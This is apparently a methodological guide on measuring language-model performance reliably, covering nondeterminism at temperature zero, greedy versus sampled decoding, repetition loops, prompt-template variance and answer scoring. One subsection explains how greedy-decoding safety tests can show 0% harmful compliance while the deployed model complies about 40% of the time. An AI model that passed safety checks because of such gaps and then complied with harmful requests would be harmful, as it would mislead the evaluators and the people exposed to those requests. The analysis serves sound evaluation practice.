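| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, default thinking mode | The service accepts and ignores it | *PerfArena* |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reasoning models, directly | The service allows only the default temperature | *PerfArena* |
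| OpenAI reasoning models, through a gateway | The gateway drops the setting without warning | *Wrong and More Confident* |
| Claude Opus 4.7, through a gateway | The gateway ignores the setting | OpenRouter |

DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, warns that setting the temperature "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". A researcher could therefore honestly report using temperature zero when the model had sampled every answer at the default temperature. The runs are then random draws, and the variance between them may be large. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, marks the "temperature zero" results of such models with an asterisk.

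If a model answers without reasoning first, a researcher can check whether the service uses temperature zero by asking for the opening paragraph of a story 20 times. At temperature zero, most of the answers should share a long identical opening, as the Feynman completions did. If the service samples, the answers will usually differ within the first few words.

Even when a service accepts temperature zero, repeatability varies widely between models. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, Jacopin (2026) asked nine models to write the same Python program at that setting, 10 or 50 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned identical text in all 50 runs, while Mistral Medium returned 50 different texts.

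### Different words, same score

A change in the text matters to most experiments only if it changes the score. Mistral Medium wrote 50 different Python programs, and all of them passed their tests, so the score didn't vary. When Jacopin asked for a program in Rust, the model again wrote 50 different programs, but only 31 of them compiled and passed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six different versions of the Rust program in ten runs, and every version passed all 28 tests.

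Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave differently worded responses to more than 90% of the MATH500 problems across the 12 configurations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one point. Many of the differently worded responses reached the same final answer, and some of the changes in correctness canceled out. The variation would matter more in a study of the text itself. On AIME'24, the length of this model's response to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations.

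*M-GATE* argues that the variation left at temperature zero affects only the few items where the model gives two options nearly equal probability. This is plausible when the answer is a single letter. But in a long answer, a near-tie can occur at any of hundreds of tokens, and an early change can alter all of the reasoning that follows.

Results seem especially unstable on tasks where a model works as an agent, taking many steps in a row. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested models on building websites at temperature zero, both with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback began only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have been identical in the two conditions. But between conditions, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail for one model, and 104 of 820 (12.7%) did for another.

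In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that short mathematical answers were much more stable. They submitted each of 6,596 wordings of 902 arithmetic problems twice, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. About as many switched in each direction, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

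### What the leftover variation is worth

These switches produce variance between runs, E[σᵢ²], which greedy decoding would ideally reduce to zero. Two runs are enough to estimate it. If a model answers an item correctly with probability *x*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is twice the variance of a single run. So if *d* is the share of items whose score differs between two runs, E[σᵢ²] is about *d*/2.

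Faghih and colleagues found a switching rate of 2.2% for Qwen3 8B, which gives an E[σᵢ²] of 0.011. In the running example, the model scored 72% on 100 items, so the total variance is 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. At this switching rate, variation between runs would make up only about 5% of the total. The standard error of 4.5 points already includes this variation and would fall only to 4.4 points if we averaged an unlimited number of runs.

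The leftover variation matters more for a claim about a fixed set of items. If the answers can switch, even the 6-point improvement on the running example's own 100 items needs an error bar. Assuming that items switch independently and at the same rate in both conditions, the standard deviation of the difference due to runs alone is

√(*d* / *n*)

where *n* is the number of items. At a switching rate of 2.2%, this is 1.5 points, and the 95% margin is about 3 points on either side. The improvement on these items would still be clear. At 12%, roughly the rate in *WatchPoint*, the margin is nearly 7 points and the 6-point improvement could be noise. Simply rerunning the unchanged prompts would then change about 12 scores, almost as many as the 14 that changed when the researcher added the sentence.

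Rerunning a prompt does not show how the model would respond to another wording of the same question. Faghih and colleagues found that, under greedy decoding, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings of the same question differed in up to 16.4%.

### A small repeat test

A researcher can measure the switching rate without repeating the entire study, for example by drawing 200 items at random, submitting each exact prompt twice and counting how many scores differ. If four do, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. Even if no scores differ in a sample of 100 items, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

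The two runs should differ in the ways that real runs do. Sending the second set at another time of day exposes it to a different server load, and shuffling the items changes which prompts the server processes together. The researcher should also turn off response caching, since a stored copy would always match. The model, prompt format and answer length should match those in the main study, because a rate measured on single-letter answers is weak evidence of the rate for long ones.

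It helps to record both the share of texts and the share of scores that changed. If only the text changes, one run per item is enough for a study of accuracy. If the scores change often enough that √(*d*/*n*) is large compared with the expected effect, the researcher can run each item several times in each condition and average its scores before comparing the conditions.

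## When greedy decoding suits an experiment

Researchers have good reasons to choose greedy decoding. It needs only one run per item, other researchers can reproduce the result almost exactly, and the output is supposed to be the model's most probable response. Whether these reasons hold depends on the model and on what the experiment is meant to measure.

### The case for a greedy answer

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, gives the last of these reasons, arguing that greedy decoding isolates each model's most probable output, whereas sampling would mix the model's way of expressing confidence with random noise. In this preregistered study, seven small open models answered 524 trivia questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the readable ratings were 95 or higher, so they did little to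 separate right answers from wrong ones.

Greedy decoding is also useful as a control for random token choice. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) examined a text-to-speech model that miscounts repeated words. With sampling, the model got the count exactly right for 8.3% of repetitive texts and 83.3% of comparable texts without the repetition. With greedy decoding, the figures were 11.1% and 83.3%, so the failure did not depend on random token choice.

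Greedy decoding can save many runs. *Light-R1* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, reports that one model's score moved by more than 3 points between evaluations with 16 or fewer sampled answers per question, so the developers used 64.

Repeatability is a weaker reason to use greedy decoding. Rounding differences can change a greedy answer, and some services ignore the temperature setting. Sampling is also repeatable if the researcher fixes the random seed and the machine's arithmetic is deterministic.

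### The most probable token and the most probable answer

Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts its answer with "It" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4. After "It", the most likely next token is "depends", with probability 0.4. After "No", the answer ends with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "It depends", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though the complete answer "No" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

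*Large Language Models* (2026) explains that greedy decoding can miss such answers because it never changes an earlier token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, a greedy test can miss a passage the model has memorized.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for it on one tightly constrained puzzle and found that each model assigned its greedy answer a higher probability than the reference solution. But the greedy answer was also correct, and comparing only two answers can't rule out that another is more probable.

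Even the most probable long answer may be sampled very rarely. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model whose top word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Sampling from this model would reproduce the first ten greedy words about once in 2,900 attempts.

The final greedy answer can also differ from most of the model's sampled answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, describe a problem in which a boy has paid $60 for ten karate classes and wants to know how many he can miss before the cost exceeds $10 per class. The model's greedy answer, 4, was correct, but 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. The model got 4 by luck, because its greedy working subtracted 6 dollars from 10 classes. With greedy decoding, the model would still score full marks on a problem it usually gets wrong.

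### How a 40% behavior becomes 0%

Suppose that a model's first token determines whether it refuses a harmful request or complies, and that at temperature 1 it has a 40% chance of complying with each of 100 prompts. Greedy decoding produces 100 refusals, so the measured compliance rate is 0%, and the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit for new prompts at about 3%. A company that deploys the model at temperature 1 would see it comply with about 40% of such requests. Testing more prompts like these with greedy decoding would lower the upper limit, moving it further from the 40% rate in deployment.

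One sampled run of each prompt costs the same and gives an estimate near 40%, with a standard error of 4.9 points.

Greedy decoding also distorts comparisons between conditions. The table shows what happens if an added safety instruction changes the chance of complying by the same amount on every prompt.

| Chance without the instruction | Chance with it | True change | Change under greedy decoding |
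|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | −30 points | 0 |
| 90% | 60% | −30 points | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | −10 points | −100 points |

In the first two rows, a greedy experiment cannot detect a large improvement, however many prompts it uses. In the third row, it makes a modest improvement look ten times as large. The chance of complying varies across real prompts, so the measured rate would rarely be exactly 0% or 100%. It would be the share of prompts on which that chance exceeds one half.

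Whether greedy decoding can detect a rare behavior depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. If a model has a 1% chance of complying on every prompt, sampling one response to each of 300 prompts gives a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once, while greedy decoding will never show it. If the model always complies on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the two methods are equally likely to find the behavior.

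*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), a polemic against deterministic output, argues that greedy safety tests systematically underestimate risk. That is right for behaviors that are unlikely on each prompt, including most of those that safety researchers worry about. But if a behavior had a 55% chance on every prompt, a greedy test would overestimate its rate as 100%.

Greedy decoding may also have contributed to Cacioli's result. If a model has a 0.40 probability of writing 95, 0.35 of writing 80 and 0.25 of writing 60, its greedy rating is always 95, while its sampled ratings average 81. Cacioli acknowledges that a higher temperature might produce more varied ratings and limits the conclusion to the models' default behavior with this type of prompt.

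### Repetition loops

Under greedy decoding, reasoning models also often get stuck repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, 76% of answers from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped, compared with 37% from a version with 32 billion.

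One of their explanations resembles the 40% example. Suppose that at some point in a proof the model should move on to the next step 70% of the time and restate a known fact 30% of the time. If it hasn't learned to distinguish the right next step from four wrong ones, it divides the 70% equally among the five, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is then the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding picks it. The same choice soon comes up again, and each repetition makes another more probable. Sampling would break out of the loop, though often with a wrong step. Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap, since the model still hasn't learned which step is right.

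Loops affect some items more than others. With greedy decoding, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. Adding a sentence to the prompt could therefore change the score by changing how often the model loops, even if the model gets no better at mathematics.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. The researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on small sets of mathematics problems, repeated each training run with four random seeds, and averaged the scores on six benchmarks. The main scores used four sampled answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The researchers then tested the same trained models with one greedy answer per problem.

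The reported greedy scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, were 12 to 18 points below the sampled ones. Greedy decoding also raised the standard deviation across training seeds from 0.4–1.0 points to 2.7–9.6 points. Four ways of choosing 56 training problems gave scores within half a point of one another under sampling, but the scores ranged from 39.3 to 45.1 under greedy decoding, and the method with the best sampled score came third. When the standard deviation is ten times larger, it takes a hundred times as many training runs to estimate the mean score with the same precision.

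Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to endless repetition, but different token limits may explain part of it. Greedy answers were limited to 12,288 tokens and sampled ones to 32,768, so some greedy answers may have been cut off even though they weren't looping. Averaging four answers per problem would also have reduced the spread in the sampled scores.

For the other model, Qwen2.5-Math, greedy and sampled scores agreed to within 1.7 points after training. Before training, it had looped about as often as DeepSeek-R1-Distill on the problems available for training, in 21% of greedy answers compared with 23%. The frequency of loops is therefore a poor guide to how much a score will change. Loops also reduce the savings from greedy decoding, as they accounted for 42% of the tokens that Qwen2.5-Math generated in this test and 32% of those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

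### When greedy decoding scored higher

In 2024, Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 sampled runs on seven benchmarks, and greedy decoding scored higher on most of them. The gap was largest in programming, where Llama 3 8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On multiple-choice questions, the two methods scored within 3 points of each other for every model. The main exception to greedy decoding's lead was AlpacaEval, a set of fairly simple open-ended requests, where sampling usually did slightly better.

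Greedy decoding can help with arithmetic because, as *Control the Temperature* (2025) suggests, few choices lead to the right result when the next token in the working is a number. Sampling a less probable token at that point often makes the answer wrong.

Song and colleagues tested models that give fairly short answers, and sampled at temperature 1 without excluding improbable tokens. Reasoning models write far more, and their developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. *Light-R1* reports that such models generally do better with sampling. Qwen's *Quickstart* guide for Qwen3 warns users not to use greedy decoding when the model is reasoning, because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition.

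Some researchers still prefer greedy decoding for these models. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it in the main experiment, for reproducibility and to avoid overstating the new model's performance, even though sampling reduced repetition and raised the scores of both the new model and the model it was based on. That choice is reasonable if both models repeat themselves equally often, but if the new method mainly reduces repetition, a greedy comparison will make it look better than it would in normal use.

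### Models that stand in for groups of people

When social scientists use a model to simulate the answers of many people, the variation between answers is part of the result. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, asked four models to fill in a depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, as patients from different demographic groups. For twelve of the groups, Keough compared 30 answers at default settings with 30 at temperature zero.

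At temperature zero, the 30 answers from Gemini 3 Flash contained only 1.5 distinct sets of responses on average, and those from GPT-4o-mini contained 1.9. Temperature zero narrowed the answers from DeepSeek-V3 less and hardly changed those from GLM-4.7. In 15 of the 48 combinations of model and group, at least a fifth of the default answers fell on each side of a score of 10, the usual threshold for treatment. Temperature zero tended to hide this split by putting the patient on one side. It was much better at identifying the typical result, matching the most common default severity category in 90% of combinations.

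Default sampling doesn't produce a realistic population either. Keough points out that 30 answers to one fixed patient description can't contain the differences between 30 real patients.

Too little variation also inflates effect sizes. A common measure divides the difference between two groups' means by the standard deviation of the individual answers. If two groups of people give average ratings of 4.0 and 4.5 with a standard deviation of 1.25, the effect size is 0.4. If a model gives the same averages with a standard deviation of 0.05, the effect size is 10. If the standard deviation is zero, the effect size is undefined.

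In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) repeated 14 psychology experiments on four models, with 1,000 responses for each setup. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, twelve effect sizes exceeded 4 and the largest was 21.6, while none of the human studies in the replication project they used for comparison had an effect above 2. Raising the temperature was only a partial remedy, because at 1.5 two of the models gave usable answers for just 5 of the 14 experiments.

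### Matching the decoding to the question

The evidence supports choosing the decoding method according to what the researcher wants to know.

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| How does a product that uses greedy decoding behave? | Greedy decoding |
| Did random token choice cause this result? | Greedy decoding alongside sampling |
| How often does a product that samples give harmful answers? | Sampling at the product's settings |
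| How well does a reasoning model solve long problems? | Sampling at the developer's recommended settings |
| How strongly does a model favor each one-token answer? | Next-token probabilities |

Next-token probabilities show how likely each answer is, as sampling does, but take as little computation as greedy decoding. In the running example, the researcher submits each multiple-choice question once and reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. If the vocabulary has separate tokens for a letter with and without a space before it, the researcher adds their probabilities together. The researcher then divides each letter's probability by the total for all four to get its share. If B has 0.50, C has 0.40 and A and D have 0.01 each, the total is 0.92 and B's share is 0.54.

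If the total is low, the model would usually begin with another token, such as "The", and the shares describe an answer it would rarely give. Some services report probabilities for only a few top tokens or for none.

With this method, a single run shows the 40% chance of complying as 0.40. In the earlier near-tie, where a small change to the prompt switched every greedy answer from B to C, the researcher would see the probability of B drop by only 6 points.

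The method also works for longer answers if the researcher specifies the exact words. The software passes the whole text through the model once and multiplies the probabilities of its successive tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* uses this to calculate the chance that a model will reproduce a passage word for word, which takes less computation than generating the passage. When a model reasons before answering, the researcher has to estimate the chance of a final answer by sampling, because too many different texts lead to that answer to add up their probabilities.

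## Prompts and test items as samples

With any decoding method, the answers come from particular items in a particular template. The standard errors calculated so far account for the sampling of items but not for the choice of template, as if every other wording would have produced the same score. Psychologists have known about this kind of mistake since the 1960s.

### Nouns, verbs and the fixed-effect fallacy

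*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells a thought experiment that the psychologist Edmund Coleman proposed in 1964. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. An experimenter who believes nouns are easier picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests many people on them and finds that they spell the nouns significantly better. A second experimenter, who believes verbs are easier, picks other words and finds that people spell the verbs significantly better.

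Both results can come from correct arithmetic. Words differ in difficulty, and the first experimenter happened to pick easy nouns while the second happened to pick easy verbs. Their significance tests accounted for chance in the choice of people but not in the choice of words. Testing more people would only make each experimenter more confident, and repeating the first experiment with the same words would probably give the same result.

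The psychologist Herbert Clark named the problem in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Statisticians treat a factor as fixed when the study includes every version they want to draw conclusions about, and as random when the versions studied are a sample from a larger population. The fixed-effect fallacy is generalizing to all wordings or items from a statistical test that does not account for variation among them.

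Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, used simulations to show that the fallacy can raise the false-positive rate to at least ten times the intended one in extreme cases, which would mean 50% instead of 5%. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, simulated brain-imaging experiments in which people respond to words or pictures. Compared with the usual analysis, an analysis that allowed for moderate variation among the stimuli reduced the estimated effect, relative to its uncertainty, by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli.

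Psychologists usually treat the people in an experiment as a sample but forget that the words are a sample too. In an experiment on a single language model, the test items correspond to the people, and the template is the factor that researchers tend to forget. *The generalizability crisis* (Yarkoni, 2020) argues more broadly that a verbal claim and the statistical test behind it must refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. A test with one template covers only prompts in that template, so it is too narrow to support the claim "adding this sentence improves accuracy," which refers to any reasonable prompt.

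### Counting mangoes

Ball and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4, then a leading model. They gave it lists made up of the words "mango" and "peach" and asked how many times "mango" appeared. The first wording put the question before the list, and the second put it after. They also tried replacing the words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", and making "mango" appear 70% of the time instead of 50%. Each percentage in the table is the share of correct answers in 500 trials.

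| List length | First wording | Second wording | First wording, other words | First wording, 70% "mango" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 88.6% | 53.6% | 31.8% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 7.6% | 17.6% |

With lists of 20 words, moving the question raised GPT-4's counting accuracy from 48.2% to 76.2%, while changing the words lowered it to 29.6%. A researcher who had tried only one version would have reported a precise figure for GPT-4's ability to count, but that figure would have depended heavily on the version used.

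The last column reproduces the disagreement in Coleman's story. Making "mango" more common lowered accuracy by 17.4 points with lists of 20 but raised it by 6.6 points with lists of 30. Both differences are statistically significant, so two researchers who chose different list lengths could have published opposite conclusions.

Random token choice doesn't explain these gaps. The researchers sampled the answers at a temperature of either 0.7 or 0.9 (the paper gives both values). But they generated a new list for every trial, so the 500 trials are 500 items with one run each. The standard error of about 2 points therefore already includes variation from both the lists and the sampling of answers. The 28-point gap between the wordings is more than nine times the standard error of the difference. Greedy decoding would not have made the two wordings equivalent, although it would have removed the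 randomness in the answers.

The usual 95% margin of error for the score of 48.2% is ±4.4 points. Ball and colleagues point out that this margin is correct only if the choice of lists is the sole source of variation. For a claim about counting in general, the true margin is at least this large and could be far larger.

### Separating templates from items

To measure how much the template matters, a researcher can use a crossed design, in which every item appears in every template. A simple model of each score is then

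score = overall mean + template effect + item effect + template-by-item interaction + run noise

Suppose the researcher in the running example puts the 100 computer science questions into each of ten templates, and the overall mean across all 1,000 prompts is 72%. If one template averages 68%, its template effect is −4 points. If the model gets the Python question right in nine of the ten templates, the item effect for that question is 90% − 72%, or +18 points.

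Together, these effects predict a score of 0.72 − 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.86 for the Python question in that template. If this is the one combination that the model gets wrong, the actual score is 0. The remaining −0.86 is mostly the template-by-item interaction, which measures how much better or worse an item does in a particular template than the two separate effects predict. Run noise is how much the score would change if the researcher submitted the same prompt again, which is usually little or nothing under greedy decoding.

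A mixed model is a regression that treats some factors, here the templates and items, as random samples from populations. It is used more to estimate how much templates vary in general than to describe these ten. *To transform or not to transform*, which applies mixed models to reaction times, explains that treating factors as random lets researchers judge whether an effect generalizes beyond the units they sampled. The model estimates one variance component for each random term.

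When every item appears in every template, researchers can estimate the variance components mostly by subtraction. Suppose the ten template averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 0.0025. Some of that variance comes from the interaction between templates and items and from run noise, because each average covers only 100 items. If the scores have a variance of 0.06 after the researcher removes the template and item effects, the interaction and run noise contribute 0.06/100, or 0.0006, to the variance of the template averages. That leaves 0.0019 for the templates themselves, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Statistical software estimates all the components together, usually by finding the values that would make the observed data most probable. For scores of 0 and 1, researchers often use a logistic version of the model, which adds the effects on the log-odds scale.

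With only one run of each prompt, the software can't separate the interaction from run noise. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, makes the equivalent point about psychological experiments with one observation per cell. Under greedy decoding this is a minor problem, because a small repeat test shows how much of the leftover variance is noise.

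The components give a standard error for a claim about both new items and new templates. With *K* templates, *n* items and one run of each prompt,

Var(mean) = Var(template) / *K* + Var(item) / *n* + Var(interaction and noise) / (*K* × *n*)

In the example, the variance between items is about 0.14. With one template and 100 items, the variance of the estimate would be 0.0019 + 0.0014 + 0.0006 = 0.0039, so the standard error would be 6.2 points rather than the 4.5 given by the usual formula. With 1,000 items, it would be 4.6 points rather than 1.4. Adding items cannot bring the standard error below 4.4 points, because the first term depends only on the number of templates.

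### When the experiment compares two conditions

Most experiments on prompts measure a difference, such as the gain from adding "Read every option before you answer". If both conditions use the same template, its effect on the score cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, but any variation in the gain between templates remains. The table shows two imaginary outcomes with three templates.

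| Template | Without the sentence | With it, if the gain is steady | With it, if the gain varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| 2 | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 | 80% | 86% | 78% |

The average gain is 6 points in both cases. If the gain is the same for all three templates, the researcher can measure it correctly with any one of them, even though the templates differ by 20 points in accuracy. If the gain varies, the researcher would report a gain of 14 points, a gain of 6 or a loss of 2, depending on the template.

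In a mixed model, this variation is a random slope. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of reasoning, contrasts random slopes with random intercepts, which give each unit its own offset. In the table, random intercepts would capture the templates' different scores without the sentence, and random slopes would capture their different gains from adding it. In a model with only random intercepts for templates, the sentence would still have the same effect in every template.

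Ignoring the slopes can produce many false positives. Suppose that the sentence makes no difference on average, but its effect varies across templates with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher tests it in one template with 100 items, where the usual standard error of the difference is 3.7 points. The chance of a significant result is then about 24% instead of 5%. With 1,000 items it rises to about 66%, because the researcher measures the sentence's effect in that one template more precisely. These false positives would be split evenly between apparent gains and apparent losses.

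Adding test items helps researchers learn about one template but is a poor way to learn about prompts in general. How many templates a study needs depends on how much the effect varies among them.

### How large the differences are

The best-known figure is from Sclar and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that changes in prompt formatting could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That is the largest gap they found, not a typical one, and the model is small by later standards. A maximum also tends to grow as researchers try more formats and tasks, so it can't be used as a variance component.

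Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) estimated the components directly in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. In December 2025 they asked 12 models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and sampled 100 responses to each prompt from each model. An automated system rated the originality of every idea, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

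| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model-by-prompt interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses to one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The choice of prompt affected originality almost as much as the choice of model did, but it hardly affected the number of ideas, so no single figure describes how sensitive models are to prompts. The interaction between prompt and model is also large enough to matter, since a prompt that helps one model may help another less.

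The 36.4% does not measure sensitivity to rewording, however, because only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic instruction, with a changed phrase, format or order, or with typing errors. Five were strategies meant to change the answers, such as telling the model to act as a highly creative person or to avoid generic ideas. The study also used only one object, so it can't show whether the same prompts would work as well for another, such as a brick.

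Haase and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt's share. They calculated it by resampling responses within each combination of model and prompt, which keeps the same ten prompts every time. The interval is therefore valid for those prompts but far too narrow for prompts in general, even though they warn about the fixed-effect fallacy. Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of the variance between prompts. If prompt effects are normally distributed, the true variance could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the estimate. With the other components unchanged, the prompt's share could then be anywhere from about 21% to 66%.

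*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests rewording more closely. The study ran 13 models with greedy decoding on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini, one of the 13, paraphrased each question several times. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about 5 points. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 76.3% to 73.7% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

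Results on individual questions were much less stable. The older model GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on TruthfulQA with the original wordings and 52.7% using its most common result across all wordings of each question, but the result differed for 16.5% of the questions. The changes in the two directions nearly canceled out, so the average barely changed.

The factual tests graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so a change was not always between right and wrong. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. It got 9.1% right with the original wordings and 6.8% right by the most common result, so at most 15.9% of the questions can have moved into or out of the correct group. The other changes must have been between an incorrect answer and no attempt.

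The steady averages are also weaker evidence about templates than they appear. Each question had its own paraphrases, so an awkward phrase affected only that question, and the effects of wording largely averaged out over hundreds of questions. A template applies the same phrase to every item, so a confusing phrase can lower the whole score.

Paraphrasing had a consistent effect on GSM8K, where all 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points. The models may have seen the original problems during training, or some paraphrases may have been harder to follow. A few may have changed the problem. People checked about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, had exactly the same meaning. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

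The models in that study date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Smaller formatting changes have also affected results in other areas. Lin cites 2025 work by Oh and Demberg, who found that models' moral judgments could shift dramatically when the label "Case 1" was changed to "(A)".

### Which templates count as the population?

A mixed model treats the templates as a random sample, but researchers almost never draw them at random. They write a few that seem natural or copy them from earlier papers. Nobody has a list of all reasonable prompts, so it is hard to say what the sample represents. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022) raise this objection against Yarkoni in *There is no generalizability crisis*. They argue that the universe of possible ways to measure a psychological concept is "impossible to define", and that the concept is more than the ways of measuring it.

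This is a strong objection to claims about all possible prompts. But a researcher can define a smaller population by writing down a rule that generates templates. The researcher then draws templates from it at random and limits the claim to what the rule can produce. In the running example, six opening lines, four styles of option label and three closing phrases make 72 templates. If the researcher draws ten at random, the standard error applies to all 72, and anyone else can draw another ten to check the result. Ball and colleagues' lists already work this way. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to fill a 20-word list using two words, and a short program draws from them.

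Faghih and colleagues give a more elaborate rule for paraphrases. A named model writes them from fixed instructions. A program rejects any that share 80% or more of their words with the original, and two further checks reject any that seem to change the meaning. Other researchers can follow the same procedure, but the paraphrases may not represent what people type. The paper describes the resulting variation as a conservative lower bound on the variation among real users. That is uncertain, because the rule removes near-copies of the original, which real users may well write and which probably change the answer less often.

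The choice of templates can also bias the score. Lin lists reporting only the best-performing prompt as a common failure. If template effects have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the best of ten templates will be nearly 7 points better than the average template, and a mixed model can't correct for this if the other nine aren't reported. Mixing different kinds of prompt causes another problem. Haase and colleagues' ten prompts include both rewordings and strategies, so the reported variance doesn't describe either group on its own.

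A company that always uses one template can treat it as fixed rather than as a sample from a population of templates, just as someone who cares only about a published benchmark can treat its items as fixed. The company can conclude that the added sentence helps in its own product, but it has no evidence that the sentence would help in anyone else's.

### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Some of the measured differences between templates may come from the scoring. Many studies use a short program to extract the answer from the model's output. If the program looks for "Answer: B", it will mark "The second option is correct" as wrong. A template that encourages full sentences will then lower the score even if the model chooses the same options.

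Suppose that a model gets 72 of 100 items right with one template and 60 with another, an apparently large template effect. The scoring program, however, could not read 2 of the answers from the first template and 18 from the second. Among the readable answers, the model got 72 of 98 right with the first template and 60 of 82 with the second, which is about 73% for both.

Hua and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. When they replaced rigid scoring with another language model that judged whether each answer was correct, scores varied much less between templates and the models' ranking became more consistent. They also criticize scoring based on the probabilities of the answer options.

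Their result is a good reason to distrust large template effects in studies that don't describe their scoring, especially older ones, but it doesn't explain all such effects. In one of Ball and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 replied that "mango" appeared 6 times in a list where it appeared 7 times, which is wrong on any reading. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer and graded all paraphrases consistently, yet many results still changed with the wording. The small changes they found in average accuracy fit well with Hua and colleagues' view that modern models are fairly robust overall, but the instability on individual questions shows that the template-by-item interaction can still be large.

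If a model that judges answers accepts some well-written wrong ones, it will hide real differences between templates as well as false ones. To guard against both false and hidden differences, a researcher can count the unreadable answers for each template and check a sample of the judgments by hand, without knowing which template each answer came from.

Whether an answer that the scorer can't parse counts as an error depends on how the answers will be used. If they go straight into a program that accepts only a single letter, a full sentence is a failure, and the template effect measured with rigid scoring is the relevant one. If people will read the answers, the researcher should score the answers' meaning.

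## Power: how many test items a comparison needs

Even with a single template, a comparison between two conditions needs enough items to distinguish a real difference from chance in the choice of items. The number needed depends mainly on the size of the difference and how often the two conditions produce different results on the same item.

### Comparing the conditions item by item

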